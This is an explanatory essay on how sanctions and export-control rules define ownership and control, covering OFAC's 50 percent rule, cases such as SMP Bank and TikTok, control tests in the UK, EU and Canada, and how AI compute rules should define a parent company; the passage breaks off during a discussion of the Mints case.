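# Ownership Thresholds in Sanctions and Export Controls, How Companies Restructure Around Them, and How AI Compute Rules Should Define Control

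## How sanctions reach companies that are not on the list

Economic sanctions are legal restrictions on dealings with particular people, companies or countries, which governments impose to change conduct or cut off money. Export controls restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who may receive them. Both work largely through lists of names. But a person on a list can own companies that are not on it, so the government also needs a test for which of those companies a listing covers. One test is a fixed percentage, under which a company is treated like its listed owners once they hold, say, half of it. Another is whether a listed owner actually controls the company, whatever the size of the stake. A newer test, now part of US rules on AI chips, is the location of the ultimate parent, the company at the top of a corporate group's chain of ownership.

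Owners adjust their holdings to whichever test they face. A businessman who expects sanctions can reduce his stake in a company to 49 percent, place a holding company between himself and the business, or transfer shares to a relative.

Two agencies administer most US sanctions and export controls. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs financial sanctions, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls.

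### Listing, blocking and licensing

OFAC's main list is the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List). A listed party's property is blocked, or frozen, and no one under US jurisdiction may deal in it without a licence. OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) defines "property" to include present, future and contingent interests. If a listed person applies to a US bank for an account and sends an initial deposit, the bank must refuse the account and freeze the deposit. If a customer only asks whether he may wire money to a listed person, the bank tells him no and freezes nothing. If he instructs the bank to send the wire, the bank must block the money and report to OFAC within ten business days.

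Ownership matters because blocking applies to a blocked person's interest in property. OFAC contrasts blocking with the treatment of a payment to an unlisted person in Iran, which the bank must reject but does not freeze, because no blocked person has an interest in the money.

Export-control lists work on goods and technology. The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign parties to whom exports of controlled goods need a licence. In BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the agency cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its authority to keep a list of foreign persons and to restrict what reaches them, whether by export from the United States, by re-export from another country or by transfer within one. An Entity List entry by itself freezes no bank account. It obliges the supplier to get permission before shipping. (The same notice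 prolongs, to 10 January 2027, the suspension of a 2025 rule that would carry such requirements over to affiliates of certain listed companies.)

Sanctions would be easy to evade if they applied only to the names on the list. Suppose OFAC lists a man who owns all of a trading company. If the sanctions covered only him, the company could still open accounts, receive dollars, buy machine parts and pay him the proceeds. OFAC could list the company too, but he could register another one faster than officials could find it and document his link to it.

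When a listing extends to companies it does not name, everyone who must comply has to identify them. The Treasury named none of Rami Makhlouf's companies when it listed the Syrian businessman on 21 February 2008. A commenter who signed as "Ex-OFAC" complained about this below a post on the trade-law site ExportLawBlog, *From The Department of Questions That Should Have Been Answered Already* (Burns, 2008). The commenter wrote that banks, insurers and exporters each had to work out which businesses Makhlouf owned and how much of them, and that by the time they had loaded the names into their screening software, there might be nothing left in US institutions to freeze.

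### Shares, votes, control and benefit

"His company" can mean one that he owns, votes in, controls or benefits from. Owning shares means holding legal title to part of the company. Votes usually come with shares, but not always in proportion. If a founder holds 10 of a company's 100 shares and each of those carries ten votes, while the other 90 carry one vote each, the founder owns a tenth of the company but has 100 of its 190 votes. Control is the ability to direct the company's affairs. It normally comes with a majority of votes, but it can also come from a right to appoint the board, a loan the company cannot repay, or a manager who takes instructions from someone outside. Benefit is a claim to the dividends and to the proceeds of any sale of the business.

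In a simple company with one class of shares and one majority owner, the same person holds the legal title to the majority stake, the benefit from it and the votes, so a test for any one of these identifies that person. But they are easily split between people. A nominee holds legal title to shares on behalf of someone else, the beneficial owner. A person can also use a holding company to control votes in a business while having only a small claim on its profits. Any legal test has to measure one of these relations, and will miss people who hold only the others.

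### The rule of 2008

OFAC uses ownership to decide which unlisted companies its sanctions reach. Under its *Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons*, a blocked person has an interest in all the property of any entity in which that person owns, "directly or indirectly, a 50% or greater interest". US persons therefore may not deal with such a company, even if it is not on the SDN List. Lawyers call this the 50 percent rule, and the law firm White & Case dates its first published version to 14 February 2008. The rule applies automatically, so OFAC makes no finding about the company, publishes nothing and sends no notice.

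The threshold is 50 percent, not a majority, though Burns thought that even the staff of OFAC's telephone hotline might not have applied this distinction consistently. It matters because a company counts as blocked even if its blocked owner holds exactly 50 percent and a single partner holds the rest, which lets the owner stop a proposal but not pass one alone.

OFAC's guidance already contained two qualifications. Some country programmes, such as those for Cuba and Sudan, had broader criteria that could include control. OFAC also advised caution with companies in which a blocked person held a significant stake below 50 percent, or which a blocked person controlled by other means, because it might list those companies later or take enforcement action. The guidance referred throughout to "a" blocked person and did not cover companies in which two held stakes.

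### SMP Bank and aggregation

That gap became a practical problem in March 2014, after Russia's takeover of Crimea. On 20 March the Treasury listed Russian officials and several businessmen close to Vladimir Putin, including the brothers Arkady and Boris Rotenberg, who had received about $7 billion in contracts for the Sochi Winter Olympics. *Treasury Sanctions Russian Officials, Members Of The Russian Leadership’s Inner Circle* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2014), which announced the listings, named one bank, Bank Rossiya. It did not name SMP Bank, which the Rotenbergs co-owned.

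Visa and Mastercard cut off cards issued by the Russian bank SMP. The bank had about $5 billion in assets and said none were in the United States. It called the cut-off "illegitimate" because the sanctions covered its owners and not the bank, according to an Associated Press report carried by Alabama Public Radio (2014). Reuters' *Russian bank SMP says Visa, MasterCard resume payment services* (2014) reports the bank's announcement that service was back by Sunday 23 March. Visa said Washington had told it that SMP and two other banks "did not meet the criteria", Electronic Payments International reported.

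SMP at first escaped the sanctions on the two brothers because neither owned half of it. Each held 38 percent, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Sanctions Spread Through Billionaires' Business Empires*, or 38.5 percent, according to Burns (2014) in *Issuing Credit Cards to Russian Oligarchs Again*. Together they owned more than three quarters of the bank, but Burns reported at the time that OFAC had informally advised it would not add the stakes together merely because the owners were related. SMP kept using the American card networks for the next five weeks, with the US government's assent.

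Sobinbank became blocked on 20 March without appearing on any list because its only shareholder was Bank Rossiya, as ExportLawBlog pointed out within days. The Moscow Times reported that Gennady Timchenko, an oil trader on the same list as Bank Rossiya, owned 80 percent of the rail freight firm Transoil and 63 percent of the builder Stroytransgaz, so the rule blocked both companies. The newspaper put his stakes in the chemicals company Sibur and the gas producer Novatek at 37 percent and 23.5 percent, too small to block either company on their own. Novatek's shares still dropped by as much as 12 percent during trading on the Friday after the listing, so investors were evidently not confident that a stake below the threshold was safe.

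On 28 April, OFAC added SMP to the list as "controlled by" the brothers, according to a Treasury release reprinted as ENEWSPF's *Sanctions Target Seven Russian Government Officials* (2014). Within a day, Mastercard announced that it would stop servicing SMP's cards, according to Interfax's *MasterCard to stop servicing SMP Bank, InvestCapitalBank cards* (2014). The executive order behind these sanctions allowed officials to list a company because of who owned or controlled it. The brothers' control was therefore enough for OFAC to list SMP, though it had not been enough to block the bank automatically in March.

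On 13 August OFAC changed the automatic rule as well. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), a company is blocked when one or more blocked persons own 50 percent or more of it "in the aggregate". This is called aggregation, and it applies even if the owners have no family tie or agreement. In *SDNs of a Feather, Aggregate Together*, published that evening, Burns (2014) gave the example of a company that is blocked because one listed person owns 1 percent and another owns 49 percent. Burns called the change a clear reversal, and Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership* describes it as overturning OFAC's earlier answers on the Russia sanctions. JD Supra noted that under the new version SMP would have been blocked from the day OFAC listed its owners, without its own entry on the list.

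Aggregation closed one way around the rule but made the rule harder to follow. Before August 2014, a US company had to check only those owners of a customer who held half or more, and there can be at most two of them. Burns objected that after the change it had to check every owner. A reader replied that the company could stop once it had cleared owners who together held more than 50 percent, because the rest could not reach the threshold, and Burns agreed. This reduces the checking for a customer with a few large shareholders, but it helps little if the customer has hundreds of shareholders or several tiers of holding companies above it.

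### The arithmetic of indirect ownership

The words "directly or indirectly" created another ambiguity, which Burns (2009) illustrated in *That Depends on What the Definition of 50 Percent Is*. Suppose a listed person X owns 51 percent of a company that owns 51 percent of a bank's customer. Multiplying the stakes gives X about 26 percent of the customer (0.51 × 0.51), so Burns concluded that the customer appeared to fall outside the guidance, even though X controlled it. The "Ex-OFAC" commenter disagreed, arguing that blocking was sensible because X could control each tier. The commenter added that blocking would give the minority shareholders a reason to press X to reduce the stake or buy them out.

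OFAC's published FAQ defines indirect ownership as ownership through entities that blocked persons themselves own 50 percent or more in the aggregate. OFAC thus eventually chose not to multiply stakes along a chain of companies. Applying the definition starts with the listed persons and adds up the stakes that blocked parties hold directly in each company. If the total is at least 50 percent, the company is blocked too and its own holdings count in full; otherwise, they do not count. The calculation repeats until no more companies become blocked.

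X's economic share is calculated differently, by multiplying the stakes along each path from X down to the company and then adding the products. The two methods can give very different answers.

| Structure | Stakes that count in the last company | Status of the last company | X's economic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| X owns 50% of A; A owns 50% of B | 50% | Blocked | 25% |
| X owns 51% of A; A owns 51% of B | 51% | Blocked | 26% |
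| X owns 49% of A; A owns 100% of B | 0% | Free | 49% |
| X owns 50% of A and 50% of B; A and B each own 25% of C | 50% | Blocked | 25% |
| X owns 100% of A and 40% of B; A owns 40% of C, B owns 60% of C | 40% | Free | 64% |

The case in which A and B each own a quarter of C shows aggregation along two paths. Both A and B are blocked, so their stakes add up to half. The 64 percent case is also from Burns, who thought in 2009 that it required blocking. Under OFAC's definition it does not. X owns only 40 percent of B, so B's large stake in C does not count, and A's 40 percent stake in C is too small by itself.

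If a blocked person X owns half of one company, which owns half of a second, and so on for n companies, the rule blocks all of them, because each has a blocked owner with exactly 50 percent. X's economic share of the last company is (1/2)^n, which is a quarter after two companies, about 3 percent after five, and less than a tenth of one percent after ten. US persons may not deal with the tenth company, even though almost all of its profit belongs to people who are not on any list.

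The rule can also cover too little, by just as wide a margin. Suppose X owns 49 percent of a company and an unlisted outsider owns 51 percent. That company owns 51 percent of a second, X owns the other 49 percent directly, and a third company is built on the second in the same way. Only X's direct 49 percent counts at each level, so the rule covers none of the three companies. Yet X's economic share is 49 percent of the first, 74 percent of the second and 87 percent of the third. For the nth company it is 1 − 0.51^n, which approaches 100 percent as n grows. The outsider has only 13 percent of the third company's profits but controls all three companies through its majority of votes in the first. If the outsider is independent, X has most of the money but no control. If the outsider is X's nominee, X also has control, and the share registers will not show it.

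The ownership rule can give two answers when companies own parts of each other, a problem one of Burns's readers raised in 2014. Suppose X is blocked and owns 40 percent of A, B owns 20 percent of A, and A owns 60 percent of B. Working outward from X, blocked parties own only 40 percent of A, so neither company is blocked. But if A and B are both assumed to be blocked, then X and B together give A 60 percent blocked ownership, and A's stake gives B the same, so both meet the threshold. The definition of "indirectly" is consistent with either result.

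X's shares in a company are X's property, so they are blocked even if the company itself is not. A US person who comes to hold the shares, or a dividend due on them, has to freeze them.

How much checking OFAC demands of a firm depends on its role in the transaction. In 2009 guidance that Burns quotes, OFAC expected banks to look into the ownership of their direct customers. It did not expect a bank that only passed on a wire transfer to research non-customers named in it, unless the bank already had information giving it reason to know that one of them was blocked.

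### Ownership without control, and control without ownership

OFAC has long stated, in FAQ 398, that its rule "speaks only to ownership and not to control", a line quoted in WilmerHale's *50 Percent is Not Enough* (2026). A company is not blocked merely because a listed person runs it, appoints its directors and owns 49 percent of it. The rule also errs by blocking a company when a listed person owns exactly half the shares but has no say in the business.

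A blocked person's control of a company still has consequences. OFAC explains in FAQ 400 that others may deal with an unblocked company that has a blocked executive, but may not enter into a contract that the executive signs, because they would then be dealing with the blocked person. The company can have someone else sign. OFAC's 2014 warning about control by means other than majority ownership also still applies, and the agency can act on it by listing the company, as it did with SMP. In its 2026 advisory on sham transactions, OFAC goes further in telling firms to look beyond equity. But if a US firm finds that a listed person runs a company and has a registered stake of 49 percent, it is not automatically prohibited from dealing with the company unless OFAC lists it. Until then, the firm has only the warning to consider.

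### The same question for chips and rented computing

US export controls restrict shipments of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but a company there can still use such chips by renting time on them in a data centre abroad. In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule on this kind of remote access. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced computing items used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Such a customer need not own the chips or any shares in the data centre, so checking the data centre's shareholders would not identify it. The rule looks instead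 at the customer's own corporate family, so its reach depends on how "parent" is defined. A Singapore start-up whose largest shareholder is a Chinese company with 49 percent may or may not have a Chinese ultimate parent, depending on whether the word means a majority of the shares, a majority of the votes or the power to direct the business.

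## The case for a fixed ownership percentage, at 50 or lower

OFAC can list a company because a blocked person controls it, as it did with SMP Bank, but its automatic rule does not cover control. The law firm Davis Polk says OFAC deliberately chose "administrability and clarity" over the widest possible reach. This is the firm's account of OFAC's reasons, and its clients have an interest in a narrow rule. The argument still deserves attention because private firms have to apply the rule and face penalties when they get it wrong.

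### Certainty and strict liability

Banks, exporters and insurers have to work out for themselves which customers the 50 percent rule blocks. Because civil liability is strict, OFAC can penalise a firm that neither intended a violation nor knew of one, as Friling Law's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule* explains. The maximum penalty for each violation is hundreds of thousands of dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

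Suppose a company applies for a bank account. One listed person owns 30 percent of the company, another owns 15 percent, and four unlisted people own the rest. The bank adds 30 and 15, gets 45, and may open the account because the total is below 50 percent. The bank needs only the company's share register and the register of any shareholder that is itself a company. A second bank with the same documents will reach the same answer, and so will an OFAC investigator three years later.

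If the test were control, the bank would also want the shareholders' agreement, the loan contracts and evidence of whose instructions the managers follow. The customer holds most of this evidence and decides what to hand over. Two careful banks might see different documents or weigh the same ones differently, and the one that reached the wrong answer would be liable even if its mistake was honest. Banks would therefore have good reason to turn away any company with a listed shareholder, even if that shareholder had no influence over it.

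Davis Polk cites OFAC's March 2026 advisory on sham transactions as an example of this uncertainty. In it, OFAC lists warning signs, such as a transfer to a relative or a sale close to the date of a listing, and tells firms to consider the "totality of circumstances". But Davis Polk points out that rich people put assets in trust for their children for ordinary reasons, and that a genuine sale is also likely to happen around the time of a listing. OFAC gave no example of how a firm might establish that a warning sign was harmless. Davis Polk adds that in several earlier cases over a trust, OFAC had penalized or settled with parties who had relied on legal advice based on its published 50 percent guidance.

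A fixed ownership percentage makes the legal test clear, but a bank still has to establish who owns the company. If it relies on a false share register, it has still broken the rule. A fixed percentage is also as useful to a sanctioned owner as it is to the bank, because he can work out exactly how much to sell to fall below the threshold.

None of this favours 50 percent over a lower figure, since comparing a total with 25 is as easy as comparing it with 50. But a lower threshold requires more checking. Under a 50 percent threshold, a firm can stop once it has cleared the owners of more than half the shares. Under a 25 percent threshold it has to clear more than three quarters, and under a 20 percent threshold more than four fifths. The extra checking may only mean asking one more owner for a passport in a family business, but it may be impossible in a company with thousands of small shareholders.

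### The Senate recommendation of 2020

In 2020, the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended that the Treasury "lower or remove the ownership threshold" for blocking companies, because a listed person can own 49 percent of a company and the company is still not blocked (press release, *Bipartisan Report Reveals How Russian Oligarchs Use Secretive Art Industry*). The subcommittee had spent two years investigating how Russian oligarchs used the art trade to evade sanctions, and it traced purchases linked to Arkady and Boris Rotenberg, the co-owners of SMP Bank. It found that companies linked to the brothers moved at least $91 million through the US financial system after the brothers were listed in March 2014. Between May and November 2014, Gregory Baltser, an art adviser in Moscow, bought more than $18 million of art with money from such companies.

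These findings give the recommendation little support. A leaked email identified Boris Rotenberg as the ultimate owner of one of the companies, Highland Ventures, and a financial institution concluded that Arkady owned another, Senton Holdings. If a listed person owns a company outright, OFAC's rule blocks it at any threshold. The sales went ahead because the auction houses treated Baltser as the buyer and did not ask whom he was buying for. The subcommittee also objected that the brothers had passed stakes to their children while continuing to run the businesses. If a father has transferred all his shares, lowering the threshold will not block the company, because his registered stake is zero.

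SMP Bank is a better argument for a lower threshold. Each brother held about 38 percent, so a 25 percent threshold would have blocked the bank on the day of the listings, even without aggregating their stakes. It would also have blocked Sibur because of Gennady Timchenko's stake, but not Novatek, where he held less than 25 percent.

Removing the threshold altogether would be much more drastic. Unless another test replaced it, a company would be blocked if a listed person owned even a single share.

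### Lower lines in US law

Congress has set lower thresholds outside financial sanctions. Two laws enacted on 24 April 2024 use 20 percent. One prohibits data brokers from supplying Americans' sensitive personal data to foreign adversaries or companies they control. The other prohibits app stores and hosting companies from serving apps that a foreign adversary controls, and it names TikTok and its Chinese parent, ByteDance.

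Both laws, which appear in the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, use the same definition of "controlled by a foreign adversary." It covers companies and people based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, any company in which they together own at least 20 percent, directly or indirectly, and anyone subject to the direction or control of a person or company already covered. A 20 percent stake therefore counts as control even if it carries no influence. The definition also reaches further down a corporate group than the percentage suggests, because if Chinese investors own 20 percent of an American company, every company it directs is covered too. Neither law explains how to measure an indirect stake, including whether to multiply stakes along a chain of companies, a question OFAC had settled for its own rule.

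The tax law of July 2025, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, combines several thresholds to deny certain energy and manufacturing tax credits to "foreign-influenced" companies. The first step is to identify the "specified foreign entities" among a company's owners and lenders. These include people and companies on OFAC's main list, named Chinese battery makers, companies based in the same four countries, and companies more than 50 percent owned by such parties. The law then sets lower limits on what specified foreign entities may hold in the company that claims the credit. The table shows these limits as summarised in the New York State Bar Association's *Tax Section Report No. 1527* (2026).

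| What the specified foreign entities have | Limit for an unlisted company | Limit for a publicly traded company |
|---|---|---|
| One entity's ownership | 25% or more | 25% or more, if the owner must report its holding |
| Combined ownership | 40% or more | 40% or more, counting only owners who must report |
| Debt | 15% or more of the company's debt | More than 15% of its publicly traded debt |
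| Appointments | Direct authority to appoint a director or senior officer | Authority to appoint a director or senior officer |

A company that reaches any one of these limits is foreign-influenced. The special treatment of publicly traded companies makes checking manageable, since US securities rules generally require only holders of more than 5 percent to report their stakes. It also creates a gap, because ten Chinese investors with 4 percent each would together own 40 percent of such a company without any of their holdings counting toward the limits.

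The debt limit covers lenders, who can influence a company without owning any of it. Burton (2025) reports in *Lender Rep on Specified Foreign Entity Status* that borrowers have responded by asking lenders to state that they are not specified foreign entities and to promise not to become one. Each lender must then work through the definition for itself.

For three of the credits, Congress added a test of "effective control" by contract. A company fails it if, in the previous tax year, it paid a specified foreign entity under an agreement that gives that entity effective control of the company's production or power plant. The law lists many of the rights that confer effective control, so a company can check its contracts against the list clause by clause. A technology licence confers effective control if, for example, the licensor may choose the factory's suppliers, direct its operation, or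 collect royalties beyond the tenth year.

Even so, the New York State Bar Association's tax lawyers sent the Treasury 31 requests for guidance in April 2026. They asked what counts as a licensing agreement and when a shareholder's ordinary vote amounts to authority to appoint an officer. They also asked whether the 25 and 40 percent limits refer to votes or to value. Until the law settles that question, the limits give no certainty, because a founder with a tenth of the shares and most of the votes would be far below both limits by value but above them by votes.

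The rules on foreign investment in US companies avoid this problem by specifying votes. Under the eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest*, a foreign investor has a "substantial interest" in a US business if it holds at least 25 percent of the voting interest and a foreign government holds at least 49 percent of the investor. The drafters evidently thought a government stake just short of half should count.

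A 25 percent line also appeared in a January 2024 BIS proposal about rented computing. US cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and of those customers' beneficial owners, defined as anyone who owned or controlled at least 25 percent of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. BIS had not finalized the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the AI reporting duty.

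That proposal used its 25 percent threshold to identify people, and reaching it triggered no prohibition. The threshold applied to each individual's stake separately, so if five people owned a customer equally, none of them would have reached it. The same would have been true of a subsidiary of a large Chinese company with widely dispersed shareholders. The provider could have traced the ownership to the top and found no one to name, except under the proposal's "substantial control" wording.

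### TikTok at 19.9 percent

The usual objection to a lower threshold is that owners will hold stakes just under it. TikTok's American business is a test of this, because a 2024 law required ByteDance to give up control of the app or lose access to US app stores and hosting.

ByteDance closed a deal on 22 January 2026 that moved TikTok's US operation into a joint venture, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). It kept 19.9 percent, according to the venture's announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. The software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX took 15 percent each. ByteDance's stake was chosen to meet a legal limit. The White House fact sheet *Trump Saves TikTok While Protecting National Security* (2025) had stated that ByteDance would hold less than 20 percent "as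 required by law".

The deal was designed to fit the ownership threshold, but it was not evasion, because ByteDance disclosed its stake and the US government approved the plan in advance under a procedure in the 2024 law. The president had to determine that a foreign adversary would no longer control the app and that the deal ruled out any operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos.

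Trump made both findings in the White House's *Executive Order 14352* (2025). The order concludes that no foreign adversary will control the venture "since ByteDance Ltd. and its affiliates will own less than 20 percent". Under the statute, a 20 percent stake is enough for control, but a smaller stake does not rule it out, because the statute also covers any company under a foreign adversary's direction. The order also gives other grounds. The venture is to run the algorithm and decide on content moderation, an American company is to store the user data, and outside security partners are to monitor the software. ByteDance chooses only one of the seven directors and has no place on the security committee. These conditions are better evidence of who directs the app than the percentage is.

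The 19.9 percent figure also understates ByteDance's remaining interest in TikTok's American business. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold another 30.1 percent of the venture, according to a memo from TikTok's chief executive that TechInformed reported. Together with ByteDance's own stake, that makes 50 percent. The 20 percent limit counts only owners tied to a foreign adversary country, so it excludes the stake of an American fund that has invested in both ByteDance and the venture.

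According to Silver Lake's announcement, e-commerce, advertising and marketing are outside the venture, in the US companies of TikTok's global group. Fortune (2026) noted that the arrangement would continue to earn ByteDance meaningful revenue and closely resembled a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier. An ownership threshold applies to a particular company, and the owner can influence which activities go into that company.

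### Real dilution and passive investors

Two Chinese-linked solar manufacturers appear to have restructured to stay under the 25 percent limit in the tax law. JinkoSolar agreed in May 2026 to sell 75.1 percent of its US manufacturing subsidiary to the private equity firm FH Capital and keep 24.9 percent, according to pv magazine's *FH Capital to acquire majority stake in JinkoSolar U.S. manufacturing* (2026). Canadian Solar had announced the same split six months earlier.

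Defenders of a lower threshold can accept that owners will stop just below it, because owners must still give up more to get there. JinkoSolar sold 75.1 percent of its US factory business for $191.5 million, according to KrASIA's *Jinko Solar sells US factory stake*. That price values the whole business at about $255 million and the 24.9 percent that JinkoSolar kept at about $63 million. Under a 50 percent rule, it could have kept 49 percent, worth about $125 million, and received almost twice the share of future profits. JinkoSolar was paid for the extra shares it sold, but the buyer now owns three quarters of the business and has a much stronger reason to run it for its own benefit.

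Canadian Solar's restructuring is weaker evidence of dilution, because no independent buyer bought a stake and the same group stayed in control. Its Shanghai-listed subsidiary took 24.9 percent of the US joint ventures and the parent, which is the subsidiary's majority shareholder, took 75.1 percent, according to PVTIME's *Canadian Solar Restructures US Operations Through Joint Ventures with CSIQ*. Counting its share of the subsidiary's stake, the parent has more than 87 percent of the economic interest. The restructuring did reduce the interest that the subsidiary's outside investors have in the US factories, and ESS News' *Canadian Solar consolidates US manufacturing under parent, including solar and storage* (2025) describes the aim as avoiding scrutiny of Chinese ownership.

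A seller can also replace some of its lost equity with contracts. KrASIA reports that JinkoSolar keeps a brand licence as well as its remaining shares. The company expects to keep benefiting from the factory, according to TaiyangNews' *JinkoSolar Selling Majority Stake In US Unit For $192M*. Such arrangements are a reason to combine a low ownership limit with rules on licences and debt, as the 2025 tax law does.

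A lower threshold burdens companies with passive investors. Under the 2024 app and data laws, five unrelated Chinese funds with 4 percent each would make a company "controlled by a foreign adversary", even if none of them had a board seat or had ever spoken to the others. The definition contains no exception for passive holdings. To get below the threshold, the company would have to issue new shares to other investors or persuade a fund to sell, even though none of the funds was exercising any influence.

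Adding a control test does not necessarily protect such investors. A US tax rule on the income of foreign governments applies when a government holds 50 percent or more of a business by votes or value, or has "effective control" of it through some other interest (Federal Register, 2025). When the Treasury proposed a definition of effective control, commenters objected that it could include the veto and consent rights that minority investors routinely request to protect their money (EY, 2026). An investor with no part in running a business might then count as controlling it.

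The harsher the penalty, the less overreach is tolerable. A solar company wrongly counted as foreign-influenced loses a tax credit, but a company wrongly covered by OFAC's rule loses access to its US bank accounts, as do all its unlisted owners. Those owners hold at most half of a directly owned company under a 50 percent threshold, but could hold up to four fifths under a 20 percent threshold. If OFAC also continued to count a blocked company's holdings in full, it would block a subsidiary at the next level down in which the listed person's economic share was only 4 percent (20 percent of 20 percent). The lower limits in tax and investment law are therefore weak precedents for lowering the threshold in financial sanctions, where the harm to other owners is much greater.

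## The case for asking who controls the company

If a listed person gives all his shares in a company to his children but still runs it, no ownership threshold covers the company. Britain, the European Union and Canada also test for control, so their sanctions extend to an unlisted company if a listed person either owns enough of it or can direct its affairs.

### How the tests define control

The British test is in regulation 7 of *The Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019*, and other UK sanctions regulations use much the same wording. A listed person owns or controls a company if they meet either of two conditions. The first is holding more than half of the shares or votes, or the right to appoint or remove most of the board. The second, usually called the control test, is met if it is reasonable to expect that the person could, if they chose to, have the company's affairs run as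 they wish "in most cases or in significant respects". Any means of influence can count, including a contract or a family relationship.

The British ownership threshold is slightly harder to meet than OFAC's. A listed person who owns exactly half the shares does not meet it, and the UK does not automatically add up the stakes of separate listed owners.

The EU's test is in its Best Practices guidance, last revised in July 2024 by the Council of the EU, which represents member governments. DLA Piper's *Changes to the EU Sanctions Best Practices* (2024) points out that the guidance is not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice can overrule it. According to JD Supra, the revision replaced the old ownership threshold of more than 50 percent with one that closely follows OFAC's rule. The guidance also lists signs of control, including the power to appoint most of the board, a majority of votes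 under an agreement with other shareholders, the right to use the company's assets, and dominant influence exercised through a front company. Any one of these creates a presumption of control unless the facts show otherwise.

Canada amended its Special Economic Measures Act in June 2023 to treat a company's property as belonging to anyone who controls the company. If a listed person controls a company, the law therefore treats the company's bank accounts as that person's property.

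| | UK | EU | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | More than 50% of shares or votes | 50% or more, adding listed owners together | 50% or more of shares or votes |
| Board | Right to appoint or remove a majority | Right or power to appoint or remove a majority | Ability to change the board's membership or powers |
| Other control | Reasonable to expect that the company's affairs would follow the person's wishes | Dominant influence, including through a front company | Reasonable to conclude that the person can direct the company's activities |

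The United States uses a control test too, but for foreign investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of US businesses for security risks. Its regulations define control as the power to decide important matters affecting a business, such as closing a factory, entering into major contracts or dismissing senior managers. An investor with that power has control even if it never uses it. Control can come from a majority of the votes, a "dominant minority", board seats, a special share, a contract or an informal arrangement to act together.

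Unlike the British control test, the CFIUS regulations also list rights that do not amount to control by themselves, such as a veto over the sale of the entire business or a right to buy new shares to avoid dilution. Such a list partly addresses investors' complaint that an ordinary veto might count as effective control under the US tax rule on foreign governments.

### Why defenders look past the shares

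An asset freeze is meant to stop a listed person from using money and property. Legal title is the part of ownership he can most easily give up, because a relative or employee can hold the shares and still follow his instructions. If the freeze depends only on title, he can free a company from it by signing over his shares, and still use the company. Britain's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of HM Treasury, gives this reason for the control test in its *Call for evidence on ownership and control in financial sanctions regulations* (2026), which describes the test as a way to stop listed people hiding behind company structures, trusts or proxies. OFAC has also begun telling firms to look beyond legal title, though its automatic rule still counts only ownership.

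The wording of the British test comes from broadcasting law. The Broadcasting Act 1990 restricted who could control a company with a broadcasting licence, but a person without a controlling interest counted as controlling the company only if he could direct it through shares or votes. In 2003 Parliament replaced that definition with the words now used in sanctions law, because the government thought the old one would "make it too easy for people to set up arrangements" that avoided it. Mr Justice Foxton traced this history in the High Court's *Litasco SA v Der Mond Oil and Gas Africa SA & Anor* (2023).

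The most disputed words in the test are "if P chose to", where P is the listed person. Under this wording, P can control a company without doing anything. HM Treasury's *Ownership and Control Test in UK Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2026) calls this "hypothetical control" and defends it by arguing that investigators often cannot show that someone is giving orders. A nominee who already knows what the owner wants may not need orders.

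HM Treasury illustrates the point with a founder who, after the UK lists him, resigns as a director and transfers all his shares to three associates. The new board runs the company without consulting him, but a deed signed before the listing lets him replace most of the directors at any time by written notice. HM Treasury concludes that he could control the company if he chose to, which seems right. But the example is a poor defence of the disputed words, because a right to appoint or remove most of the board already satisfies the first condition of regulation 7. A better example would be a founder with no deed, whose three associates would do as he asked out of loyalty or fear. Only the control test would cover his company, and a bank would have far more trouble discovering his control.

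A control test can also be fairer to passive investors than a low ownership threshold. The US app and data laws of 2024 can cover a company because of several small, unconnected shareholders, none of whom can direct it. The sanctions tests provide only part of this benefit, because they add a control test to the ownership threshold instead of replacing the threshold. A company still falls under British sanctions if a listed person owns 51 percent of its shares but has no influence over it.

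Some listed people have a large claim on a company's profits but no say in running it, so a control test misses them. Britain partly covers this gap by separately prohibiting payments to anyone if a listed person would obtain a "significant financial benefit" from the payment.

### Mints and control through political office

After the UK listed President Vladimir Putin in February 2022, the broad wording of the British test made it unclear whether he controlled every company in Russia. A head of state might do so if control can come from any source.

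The Court of Appeal considered the question in *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust & Anr* (2023). Two Russian banks were suing the businessman Boris Mints and three of his sons for about $850 million, alleging that the family had conspired with people at the banks to replace loans with nearly worthless bonds. The UK had listed one of the banks, Otkritie, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but had not listed the other, National Bank Trust, which Russia's central bank owned almost entirely.

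The Mints family, not the government, argued that sanctions extended to National Bank Trust because two people on the UK list, Putin and the central bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, controlled it. The family wanted the court to halt the lawsuit, arguing that an English court could not lawfully give judgment in favour of a sanctioned party.

The Court of Appeal rejected that ground and dismissed the appeal. Who controlled National Bank Trust no longer mattered, since even a sanctioned bank could continue its claim. But the parties had argued the question in full, and Sir Julian Flaux gave an opinion on it that does not bind later courts. The other two judges agreed with him.

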